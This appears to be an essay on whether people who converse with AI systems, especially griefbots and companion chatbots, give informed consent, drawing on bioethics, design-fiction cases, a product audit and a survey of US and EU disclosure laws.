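# Informed Consent from People Who Talk to AI Systems

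## The person in the conversation and what informed consent requires

Informed consent is permission from a capable person who has learned the relevant facts, understands them and is free to refuse. The idea comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, made the subject's voluntary consent a condition of research, and over the twentieth century the same requirement replaced an older trust in the doctor's judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. In AI ethics, the term has mostly been used about data, and whether people agreed to have their writing, voices or medical records go into a system. A separate question is whether the people who talk to the finished system should also agree first, knowing what it is.

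Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, describe companies that train AI models on transcripts of therapy sessions. They cite STAT News reporting which suggested that Lyra Health, whose services reach patients through their employers, used transcripts stripped of identifying details to develop a chatbot for sale to employers and health systems. Such platforms mostly get patients' agreement through terms of service. Suppose an employee at a firm that buys the chatbot can't sleep one night and starts typing to it about her marriage. She was never a Lyra patient, and none of her words went into the training data. Nobody has asked for her consent. Larrauri and colleagues want companies to get a separate, explicit opt-in before training on patients' sessions, which would protect the patients without helping her.

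Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) named the two roles in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, a paper on AI simulations of the dead. A data donor is the person whose data goes into the system, whether they handed it over willingly or were never consulted. A "service interactant" is the person meant to talk to the result. The paper avoids "end user" because the person who sets up such a service may not be the one who talks to it. The distinction also works for conversational AI in general, where an interactant is anyone who converses with a deployed system, whether or not they chose it. This includes the employee above, a child with a talking toy, and a caller whose bank has put a voice agent on its phone line. One person can hold both roles, as when a company trains its next model on today's chats. That person has to decide whether to talk to the system and whether to let the company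 train on their data, though a single click on "I agree" may cover both.

### The parts of consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of the doctrine, remark that writers on the subject may agree about its elements more than about anything else. There are five. Each can fail in a conversation with a chatbot, as some invented cases show:

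- Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. It can come and go. Faden and Beauchamp's example is a manic-depressive patient who cannot consent to treatment during an acute manic phase and can at other times. If a companion app (an AI system for a continuing social or romantic relationship) signs someone up in the middle of such a phase, the company has a card number and no consent.
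- Disclosure fails when the sign-up page leaves out that the company is trying two personalities to see which one keeps people talking longer.
- Understanding fails when the page states that software writes the replies and the user comes away believing that a nurse checks them.
- Voluntariness is in doubt when an employer's counselling benefit runs only through the chatbot, so that the employee can accept it or go without.
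- Authorisation fails when a tenant writes to the landlord's helpline, finds a bot there and carries on because the boiler is broken. He has put up with an arrangement without giving anyone permission for it.

Philosophers disagree about cases like the employee's. A lack of good alternatives can't by itself void consent, because then a sick person whose only other option was death could never validly agree to an unpleasant drug. One proposal discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that consent isn't voluntary when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. By that test, it matters whether the employer dismissed its human counsellors to bring in the chatbot or added the chatbot where staff had nothing before. Pressure can also come from the way someone asks. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that consent is invalid if an investigator sabotages a volunteer's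 decision by nudging. Sign-up screens raise the same concern because designers routinely use nudges there.

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) sets out a longer list, which is used by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook shaped much of modern bioethics. This list splits the last step of the shorter one into deciding on a plan and authorising it, and it adds a recommendation. In medicine, someone with duties to the patient has looked at her case and proposed a course of action. A chatbot's sign-up page has no equivalent, since its marketing is addressed to everyone.

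Faden and Beauchamp insist that none of these lists defines informed consent. On their account, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises someone else to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Disclosure matters because it helps her understand, so a surgeon about to have an operation that she performs every week can give informed consent though nobody discloses anything to her. They also distinguish authorising from complying. A child who submits to a school principal's spanking has complied without giving permission, and they think patients often do the same.

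Someone who authorises an act also takes on part, and sometimes all, of the responsibility for what follows, provided the other party acts without negligence. Companies therefore have a self-interested reason to collect consent, and interactants have a reason to want their consent to be genuine if they are going to be responsible for the consequences.

### What a conversation would need waived

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) explains why anyone has to ask for consent, which the list of parts does not. According to a review headed *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), the book argues that people have standing obligations to one another, such as not cutting each other open. A surgeon asks for consent because she needs the patient to set that obligation aside for one operation. How much consent she needs depends on the obligation, so open-heart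 surgery requires a great deal and taking a pulse very little. Manson and O'Neill wanted this approach to replace ever stricter uniform standards, which they thought left doctors to choose between hypocrisy and paralysis. Cambridge University Press's summary of the book adds that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always better.

This "waiver" view is compatible with Faden and Beauchamp's. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* combines them by holding that everyone has rights against interference, and that an autonomous authorisation suspends some of those rights for a stated purpose. The waiver view keeps a role for autonomy, since it is hard to explain why the waiver is the patient's to give without holding that the decision belongs to her. But it also requires more precision. Talking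 to someone normally breaches no obligation, so anyone who wants consent before a chatbot conversation has to name the norm that the conversation would otherwise break.

People's claim not to be misled about whom or what they are talking to is the clearest candidate for a waiver. Usually the company can respect this claim by telling them, so no waiver is needed. A waiver becomes relevant when the product depends on an illusion, as with a companion that never drops its human persona. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* discusses a model from research ethics that Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller call authorised deception. The consent form states that the investigators have misdescribed part of the study and that an independent ethics panel has found the form accurate about the major risks, and it promises an explanation at the end. A companion company could similarly tell users before they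 start that the character will claim a childhood and a job and that none of it will be true. Someone who believes she is talking to a human being has not waived her claim, because she doesn't know there is anything to waive.

It is harder to say when exposing someone to risk requires consent, because friends give bad advice and partners leave without anyone having formally agreed to those risks. People have no general claim against being exposed to risk by conversation, and an argument that assumed one would require consent for ordinary relationships too. It seems defensible to claim, more narrowly, that a company should not knowingly expose people to a serious risk for its own gain when they have no ordinary way of seeing that risk. A chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong is far from violating this principle. A product comes much closer if its maker has reason to think that some users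 will become unable to do without it, and how close depends on evidence about how often that happens.

The claim not to be experimented on stands apart from both. An exchange can be truthful and safe and still be one arm of a trial. O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, point to surveys in which many people wanted to know whether they were in a study even where the rules let researchers proceed without asking. (The vocabulary is confusing here. When Manson and O'Neill write of waiving, the person gives up a claim. When a research ethics board grants a "waiver of consent", the board excuses researchers from asking the person.)

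The company may need anywhere from zero to three permissions from the employee who uses the therapy chatbot, depending on what the chatbot does. If it presents itself truthfully, carries no serious hidden risk and runs no trials on her, the waiver view gives little reason to demand her consent. This result seems right, though some advocates of interactant consent won't like it.

### Notice and assent to terms

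Notice is often used as an easier substitute for consent. It means telling people a fact, such as that they are talking to an AI, without asking their permission. O'Rourke and colleagues make the best case for its value. They considered trials that compare treatments already in routine use, where an ethics board may let researchers skip consent, and concluded that researchers should still inform participants by default. Their reasons include respect, trust and giving people a chance to raise concerns. They also argue that people have an interest in understanding the activities and relationships they are part of, which applies rather well to chatbots. They cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a person who floats in a tank while electrodes supply the pleasant illusion of friends and achievements. Nozick argues that most of what is wrong with that life is that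 none of it is happening. Labeling an AI as an AI serves this interest directly, but it gives people no choice unless they also have a way to decline.

Assent to terms means clicking to accept a contract, whether or not the person has read it. Larrauri and colleagues rank it as the weakest arrangement governing health data, below research consent and the legal regimes that allow data to be reused without asking. They contrast it with human therapy, where a patient signs a separate form if the therapist wants to record a session for training, and can withdraw that permission at any time.

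A click can still be legally valid consent because, as Faden and Beauchamp explain, "informed consent" has two meanings. It can mean an autonomous authorisation, or it can mean whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. In their example, Carol, aged nineteen, thinks carefully and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent even if the patient had not understood it, provided that a reasonable person would have. A user who taps "I agree" before using a chatbot is usually in that patient's position.

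Many doctors confused disclosure with consent long before software companies did. In a 1982 survey of American physicians that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent described informed consent as having anything to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things. A company that equates consent with a disclosure screen is making the same mistake, which bioethicists identified decades ago.

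### Whether opening the app is already consent

One could argue that a person consents to a chatbot by using it, since nobody forces her to and she could stop at any point. Medicine routinely accepts consent by conduct. A patient who sees the needle and silently holds out an arm has, on the usual view, agreed to the blood draw, and typing a message is more deliberate than holding out an arm. Formal consent procedures don't apply to most medical care, let alone to advertising or traffic rules, which can affect health on a much larger scale. Faden and Beauchamp's history also supports this side. In their account, the term "informed consent" has belonged to medicine and research, and people who sign leases or hire agents use other words for what they do.

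The historical point settles little. Faden and Beauchamp grant that one could stretch the concept to any substantially autonomous authorisation, and whether a company owes someone a request for permission doesn't depend on what the permission is called. The argument from conduct is much better, but it depends on what the conduct can express. An outstretched arm signals consent because patient and nurse both know what the patient is agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consent as always being to an act under some description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has agreed to the examination, but not to being touched for some other purpose. In the same way, a person who opens a chatbot to get help with a cover letter has authorised that help. She opens it voluntarily, but doing so can't authorise a test of which personality she finds hardest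 to leave, because she has never considered the act under that description.

This reply sets too strict a standard, because nobody knows everything about what they agree to. Some philosophers hold that consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, even if she didn't take it. That seems a reasonable amendment. Voluntary use then authorises what the person knows about and what the company put where she would reasonably have come across it. On either version, it doesn't authorise something disclosed only in a contract that few people read.

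With the amendment in place, the objection holds for many conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot for a train time, a unit conversion or the capital of Mongolia, knowing that it is software, has agreed to everything important that will happen. The Stanford entry describes a similar case, in which a nurse with a long queue realises that her patient knows almost nothing about blood draws but still doesn't owe him a lecture on the remote risks of a clean needle. Robust consent is needed more when the risk is higher, when the matter is more private or consequential, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest or less supervision. A brief factual query rates low on nearly all of these, and routine translation and most office drafting probably do too. A consent screen before such tasks would protect nobody and would train people to click past the screens that matter.

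Some duties apply even in trivial exchanges. Exploiting a patient's ignorance is as wrong for a trivial procedure as for a grave one, so a chatbot that answers train questions still shouldn't pass itself off as a member of staff. The permission is also limited in time. Someone who asks an app for a train time in January may be confiding in it about her divorce by June. She didn't authorise that by asking about the train, and by opening the app in June she authorises only what she has learned about it since. The objection doesn't apply at all to a bank customer who rings about a lost card and gets a voice agent, because she chose to call her bank, not to talk to an AI.

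## Simulations of real people and the consent of those who meet them

Unlike the bank customer who picks up the phone and gets a voice agent, people can become interactants because of a decision by someone who has since died. Several companies sell griefbots, also called deadbots, which are AI simulations of dead people. They are a kind of digital duplicate, an AI simulation of a particular real person, living or dead. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) describes how much the products differ. With HereAfter AI, people record stories from their lives, and relatives who later ask questions hear pieces of those recordings. Project December uses a language model to write new replies in the dead person's style, and You, Only Virtual sells simulations that text or call.

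Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska observe that most academic writing on simulations of the dead has concentrated on the dead person. Besides the data donor, who is simulated, and the interactant, who talks to the simulation, they name a "data recipient", who holds the texts, emails and recordings a company would need to build it. In the first of their three invented cases, Bianca still has messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago, before anyone had heard of griefbots. Bianca is both recipient and interactant, because she uploads the messages to an app called MaNana and talks to the simulation it creates. She uses the free version and agrees to occasional advertisements in what the bot writes and says. One evening, as she cooks carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the bot tells her to order it from a delivery service instead. The company had disclosed the advertising,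 but Bianca hadn't imagined hearing it from Laura. She wants to say a proper goodbye to the bot, but the app lets her delete only her account, not the simulation.

### The Stay case

The case most relevant to interactants is that of Henry, a sixty-seven-year-old in palliative care who spends a few weeks secretly building a simulation of himself with a service called Stay. He hopes to use it to let his grandchildren get to know him and to say farewell to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. He names Rebecca and Simon as its interactants without asking them.

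A few days after the funeral, each of them gets an email with a link. Rebecca opens it and finds the conversations surprisingly comforting. Simon would rather grieve in his own way and doesn't click, so Stay sends him reminders, notifications and updates, including emails written by the simulation of his father. The daily conversations are wearing Rebecca out, but she feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted this, and she doesn't know what will happen to the bot if she does. Encouraged by a therapist, and after a long talk with Simon, she asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years and switching the bot off would breach its contract with him.

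Simon never authorised anything, and Stay's designers treated his silence as a reason to try again. Rebecca agreed, at least by her conduct, when she opened the link knowing what was behind it, but she can't withdraw her agreement. Even if the company stopped writing to both of them, the simulation would keep running and could still talk to Rebecca's children, so a right to be left alone by the bot wouldn't settle whether it should continue to exist.

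### Mutual consent

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that the donor and the interactant should both consent. A company would need an interactant's explicit agreement before introducing them to a simulation, and could ask for it before or after the donor's death. A griefbot that appears in someone's feed gives that person no chance to refuse, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would keep griefbots off social media and other public digital spaces, with an exception for historical public figures. Conversations would take place only on a dedicated platform that sends no reminders outside it. Interactants should also have a respectful way to leave. They also take up the suggestion that a community could delete a dead person's digital remains together, as a ritual.

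The rule about public spaces doesn't fully cover private shared ones. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine a woman named Anne Clark, who dies in 2040 after helping to build her own simulation, and whose family can bring it into group chats if they choose. But one relative may make that choice for the others. If a cousin adds "Anne" to a chat with eleven relatives, the reasoning behind mutual consent would require him to ask all eleven. In some settings, people have even less chance to refuse. In Arizona, the family of Chris Pelkey, who died in a 2021 road-rage shooting, had an AI rendering of him address the defendant in court, reportedly from a script by his sister. The defendant couldn't leave, although he wasn't in a conversation with the rendering.

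Asking for consent before first contact is hard because the request is itself a contact. If Simon gets an email days after the funeral asking whether he would like to meet a simulation of his father, he learns that one exists and can't unlearn it. If Henry asks while he is alive, Simon can only say no by refusing his dying father. One objection to requiring prior consent is that parents leave letters and video messages without permission, and few people think this wrongs their children. A single plain notice that a simulation exists, with no follow-up, seems close to such a letter. The case for prior consent is much stronger when the simulation speaks first or keeps writing to someone who hasn't replied, because that is harder to set aside than a letter.

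The two consents are also not equally binding. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed banning services that re-create family members and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify that a donor had agreed. They would have the company ask the recipient questions, such as whether the two ever discussed how the donor wanted to be remembered. Under these rules, the company would have to respect Simon's refusal, while Bianca could go ahead without Laura's permission after considering the questions. But in November 2025 Hollanek said that nobody can obtain consent from the dead and called the digital afterlife industry largely unregulated, Polskie Radio (2025) reported.

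The paper's rules for deleting griefbots leave a gap in its own hypothetical case. Under these rules, companies should retire a griefbot when the recipient who created it asks, or after it has been inactive for a set period. Henry created his own, so on a strict reading Rebecca and Simon would have to wait for it to become inactive, and one grandchild who kept talking to it could prevent that for years. This may not be a bad result, because Rebecca's wish to stop talking to the bot doesn't obviously outweigh Henry's wish to be there for his grandchildren, or their wish to keep it.

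### Consent for the person copied, transparency for everyone else

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm divide things up differently. In 2024 they proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates, which is a set of conditions that people with very different moral views could accept as enough to make a duplicate permissible. Stay fares rather well under it:

- The person copied must give informed consent, knowing who is making the duplicate and why, with a chance to inspect it before others meet it. Henry built his own.
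- The duplicate must have some positive value that an outsider could endorse. Rebecca's early comfort and the grandchildren's chance to know Henry are probably enough.
- Anyone who meets the duplicate must know that it is one. Both siblings do.
- Somebody must take appropriate steps to limit harm. Stay fails here, because of the reminders and the refusal to switch the bot off.
- The situation must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm's example of a violation is a man who is too busy to talk to his spouse in the evenings and sends his duplicate. After the funeral there is no real Henry to send, though one could argue that the farewell called for him while he was alive.

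A better-run company could fix the one clear failure. Suppose a reformed Stay sent Simon a single message in Henry's voice, accurately labelled as a simulation, with a working off switch. This would plausibly meet all five conditions. Danaher and Nyholm present those conditions as sufficient, so their view implies that nobody needs to ask Simon first. If mutual consent is required, however, even this one message wrongs him, because he hears from his simulated father before he has agreed to it.

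Danaher and Nyholm are stricter about duplicates of the dead. They think that anyone who wants to duplicate a person should usually get permission before that person dies. Without permission, they should wait for some period after the death, and Danaher and Nyholm mention copyright's term of about seventy years as a comparison. By that standard Bianca's version of Laura is far too early, though they leave room for exceptions. They also treat consent as continuing, so the person copied can withdraw it and must renew it before any planned change in the duplicate's form or use. Henry can no longer do either, so if Stay moves his bot to a new model in year five and gives it a face for video calls, nobody can renew his consent. The principle doesn't settle whether the bot must then stop.

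For people who meet an uninvited simulation of a close relative, mutual consent seems a better rule than transparency. Danaher and Nyholm defend transparency mainly as a protection against manipulation and misplaced trust. A patient who hears from a duplicate of her doctor that she has cancer should know that it isn't the doctor. Simon hasn't been fooled, though. He objects to his father's voice arriving uninvited, and a clearer label wouldn't help with that. For a student who chooses to consult her professor's duplicate about an essay, a separate request for consent would probably add nothing, as long as she knows what it is and is free to close the window.

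### Griefbots as medical devices

Neither approach does much to help someone who agrees freely and then can't stop. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, thinks this is likely. Grieving people usually keep a bond with the dead person, but it changes from a relationship between two people into an inner sense of the other's presence. On her account, a griefbot can keep part of that bond in a product outside the mourner. She borrows an example from the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, who thought well of the arrangement it describes. A woman called Stella talks every night to a simulation of her grandmother Jean. Lindemann points out that Stella now needs the bot to feel close to Jean, so deleting it would mean losing her again. The company can raise the price or have "Jean" recommend a T-shirt, and although Stella has the right to withdraw, she can hardly bear to use it.

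Lindemann therefore suggests regulating griefbots as medical devices for prolonged grief disorder, a condition in which grief remains intense and disabling for many months or years. Makers would first have to prove that their bots help such patients and do no harm. Only people with the diagnosis could use one, under psychological or psychiatric supervision, which would exclude the newly bereaved. These rules would have stopped Stay entirely, because neither sibling could have had the diagnosis a few days after the funeral. Simon would have received no reminders, but Rebecca would also have gone without the comfort Stay gave her.

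Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find the proposal promising but too narrow and too restrictive, because it is about bots designed to help people process grief. Bianca has finished grieving, and MaNana's makers sell companionship and entertainment. Whether the proposal is too narrow depends on which products a regulator would include. If the rule covered every griefbot, it would ban MaNana altogether. If it covered only products sold as grief treatment, companies could escape it by changing their advertising. The objection that the proposal is too restrictive is harder to answer, since an adult without a diagnosis couldn't have a griefbot however well she understood the risks. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would instead have companies explain the risks before the first conversation, with warnings that specialists help to write, much as broadcasters warn viewers with photosensitive epilepsy.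 They would also limit the services to adults.

The evidence available in 2022 was not enough to decide between them. Lindemann acknowledged that nobody had measured how griefbots affect grief. Her hopeful example was a Korean mother's single scripted meeting in virtual reality with an avatar of her dead daughter, which is very different from chatting with a griefbot every night. Medicine puts the burden of proof on the maker, which is a reasonable policy for a product aimed at people in distress. But that policy is about whether to sell the product, and it would leave most interactants with nothing to consent to.

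A larger group, of twenty-three authors including Nyholm, has since tried to fit these concerns together in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore, according to its preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025). The group judges each use of a duplicate in its own context by its harm and by proportionality, and adds four supporting values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can vary between, say, medicine and entertainment. Proportionality suits the Stay case, since a reminder about an archive of recordings is a small imposition and a reminder in a dead father's voice is a large one. However, the list doesn't name the interactant's consent. It would have to come in through appropriate access or as a way of reducing harm,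 and a company that judged the harm to be small might then feel free not to ask.

### What 93 products disclose

A relative who wants to refuse or object first has to find out the company's rules. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, checked how much of these rules the public can see. They audited 93 systems, of which 53 represented dead people, 17 represented dead pets, and 23 were related products such as persona platforms and voice-cloning tools. They read product pages, terms, privacy policies, help pages and app-store listings, but didn't open accounts, upload anything or send test deletion requests. They coded information as "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or generic, or if the answer depended on who was asking.

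Information about consent or authority was limited for 82 of the 93 systems, as was information about how to object. Information about deletion or export was limited for 77. For 53 systems, the company relied on the uploader's own claim to have the right to represent the person, and for another 12 the public pages did not make the basis clear. Only 14 prominently featured people recording or creating their own simulations before death.

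Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that a careful company with a poor website would count as thin. They used a single coder. They also searched mainly in English, so the results can't represent China, South Korea or Japan. When they drop the 20 systems they were least sure about, 64 of the remaining 73 are thin, the same 88 percent as in the full set. Of the 93 systems, 24 are static memorial pages, which nobody converses with. All 24 are thin, but so are 27 of the 29 other services for dead humans.

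The figure of 82 mostly concerns who had the authority to simulate a dead person, and whether a company explains what happens when relatives disagree. Shi and DiFranzo did not count how many services ask interactants before first contact, so the figure doesn't show how common Stay's behaviour is. The figures on objections are more relevant to Simon's position. Fifty-two systems pointed to a generic reporting process, 12 gave only an email address, 18 had no visible way to object, and 11 had a clearer procedure for complaints about impersonation or for takedowns.

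### Why one permission at the start is not enough

Shi and DiFranzo argue that even perfect consent from the donor would not last, because what the donor agreed to keeps changing. Companies replace models, relatives inherit control, and a private simulation can become public. Shi and DiFranzo trace this through four real cases.

James Vlahos recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with his dying father and built a "Dadbot" from scripted dialogue branches and edited recordings. His father clearly took part, but no public record establishes who may later alter or inherit the bot. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, gave about as strong a consent as possible when he recorded 300 phrases for a voice simulation by a company called Eternos. The simulation could then produce answers he had never given. A German report said his wife would own the simulation and could delete it, but she wasn't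 sure she would use it. Joshua Barbeau used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from her old messages, and there is no public evidence that she had agreed. In 2024, a synthetic video of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans circulated on short-video platforms. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video taken down.

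Shi and DiFranzo propose "relational authority" to supplement the single permission. A provider would keep a record of who authorised what, and update it as the simulation changes hands or gains abilities. People with a stake through their own photographs, their place in the family or direct exposure to the simulation could demand a review, but would not get an automatic veto.

This helps decide whether the bot in the Stay case should go on existing when some of the family want it gone, which mutual consent left open. Rebecca, Simon and the grandchildren all have a claim in that decision, and a review is a sensible way to hear them. But a review would be a poor way to handle Simon's wish not to be contacted by a simulation of his father, because nobody should have to win a review to avoid that contact. Shi and DiFranzo seem to accept this when they discuss Bommer's wife, because they want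 recipients to be able to leave a simulation unactivated without any suggestion that they have failed to remember the dead.

### What griefbot users report

Henry, Rebecca and Simon are characters from design fiction, a method in which writers invent a plausible product and tell a story about it to reveal its problems. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska stress that all three products they invented were already technically possible and legal. Such stories can show how a harm would happen but not how often. Bommer's wife and Qiao's father are the nearest real counterparts to Simon, but the published accounts don't describe a service pursuing either of them with reminders.

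*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) has the fullest interviews with users, covering 26 people in China. Most reported relief. One woman's friend had told her to move forward after her grandfather's death, whereas the bot would listen at any hour. Another felt guilty because she had thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she called the simulation, it seemed to forgive her, and she felt better even though she knew it wasn't real. Many interviewees knew they might come to rely on the bots too much. The bots' mistakes sometimes broke the illusion and made users step back. Better models may remove this safeguard by making fewer mistakes.

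A person can agree to talk to a simulation of her grandmother, knowing that it is software, without expecting it to change what she remembers of the real one. This effect would be difficult to put in a warning. Li and Lan heard from a woman who showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied with a story about a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. Afterwards the woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up. Li and Lan also heard from others who gradually let go of a parent's harsher side.

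Consent could cover how a griefbot speaks. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), 16 people talked to a prototype that had details about someone they had lost. In one mode it spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"), and in the other it spoke about them in the third person ("Jenny wants you to know that she misses you"). A service could offer that choice before the first conversation, which would give people something more specific to accept or refuse than "a simulation of your father".

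All of these people had chosen to take part. Li and Lan recruited through social media and required at least a month of use, so their sample excluded anyone who had quit in the first week or had never wanted a griefbot. Their interviews are good evidence about people like Bianca but almost none about people like Simon. They also complicate the plan to write rules for griefbot companies. Rules that bind only companies selling simulations of the dead would have missed most of the participants, because 20 of the 26 had used a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, usually by describing the dead person to it and correcting its replies.

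## Laws and bills, from notice to opt-in

Most of the law on conversations with AI systems requires only notice, though in some places the company has to repeat it every few hours. A North Carolina bill would require opt-in consent, so a conversation couldn't begin until the person clicked to agree.

An invented user can show how much these rules differ. Maya, thirty-four, pays for a romantic companion named Julian. She has known since she installed the app that Julian is software. On Fridays she chats with it from 9 p.m. to 1:30 a.m.

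### Notice at the first meeting

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to conversational systems since 2 August 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article covers companions and robotic pets but not recommendation systems, because people don't converse with those. The EU has postponed some of Article 50's rules on marking AI-generated content, but Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* lists no delay for the rule on telling people they are dealing with an AI.

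No notice is due where the AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission narrowed this exception in guidelines published on 20 July 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines aren't binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the article. DLA Piper (2026) reports that there must be "almost no doubt left" and that the public's general awareness of chatbots isn't enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify for the exception, but a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk doesn't. Where notice is due, a company can't satisfy the article by calling its bot an "assistant" or by putting a banner about AI somewhere on its website.

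Maya's app is a hard case. She chose Julian's voice and temperament from a menu, so it is hard to see how she could doubt that Julian is an AI. But the test concerns an ordinary careful person, and the Commission is unlikely to have named companions as an example if the exception removed most of them. A cautious company would show the notice, which Maya would have seen once, on the day she installed the app.

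The Maine Legislature (2025) required notice in a narrower set of cases. A business there must give clear and conspicuous notice if it uses a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking the chatbot is human. The law took effect in September 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *When It Comes to AI, Transparency Is Key* (2025). It sets no interval for repeating the notice, and it requires nothing where no reasonable person would be fooled. This suits the bank customer who calls about a lost card and gets a voice agent, but it does very little for Maya.

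California's companion law, SB 243, uses nearly the same trigger for adults and has applied since 1 January 2026 (LexBlog). Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the operator has to give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the companion is human. The law doesn't explain how to apply this test. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, so Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to give notice anyway. Users the operator knows are minors always get notice, along with a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also tell all users that companions may not be suitable for some minors. If Maya lived in California, that might be the only warning her app had to give her.

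The bill was originally stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that would have required notice to every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. An industry coalition that included TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called such reminders unnecessary for general-purpose models. By October the legislature had narrowed the rule for adults to require notice only when someone would be misled.

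### Notice every three hours

New York has no such test. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires the operator of a companion to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores explained the interval by saying that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

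On this reasoning, the reminder is meant to change how someone like Maya feels, since she already has the information. An earlier New York State Senate bill came closer to that aim. It would have required companies to state, aloud or in bold capitals, that the companion was a computer program and couldn't feel human emotion. The enacted rule only requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, and it lets companies choose the words.

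Washington moved in the opposite direction from California. Its bill originally included the test of whether a reasonable person would be misled, but the later text dropped it. From 1 January 2027, every user of a companion chatbot will get notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours. The law leaves the wording and placement open, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human. This could matter more to Maya than the notices if she asks Julian at one in the morning whether it is real. Mayer Brown (2026) adds that users will be able to sue under the state's consumer protection law.

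Here is what each rule would guarantee Maya, depending on where she lived:

| Where Maya lives | When she first opened the app | This Friday at nine | This Friday at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice, unless the AI is obvious | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maine | Notice, if the app could mislead a reasonable consumer | Nothing more | Nothing |
| California | Notice, if the app would mislead a reasonable person, and the statement about minors | Nothing more for an adult | Nothing |
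| New York | Notice | Notice, unless she has had one that day | Notice |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Notice | Notice | Notice |

None of these rules gives Maya anything to refuse. The notices don't require a reply, so her only choice is to close the app, which she could already do. The notices would do more for someone who believed Julian was a man, because she would learn the fact most likely to make her leave.

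Twelve states have passed laws on AI companions. Only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force at the start of September 2026, and the other nine are due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require some disclosure that the companion is an AI and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Several forbid a companion to pose as a mental health professional. Ten give minors extra protection, and California and New York have since each enacted a further law for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*; LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

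Five of the laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only humanlike bots that keep up a relationship over time. Every law except Hawaii's exempts bots that serve business purposes, so nearly all of them exempt the bank's voice agent, even though the caller, unlike Maya, never chose to talk to an AI. He has to rely on broader rules such as Maine's and Article 50.

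The four common principles that Tobey and colleagues identify don't include asking an adult for permission. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states. Its table of provisions has a column for parental consent but none for consent from adult users. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes options that include consent before a company collects or uses people's data, and labels and disclosures for the conversation itself. Two federal proposals, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act, would likewise require companies to tell users of all ages that a chatbot isn't human. American legislators have mostly treated consent as something people give for the use of their data, and have offered them notice when they talk to a chatbot.

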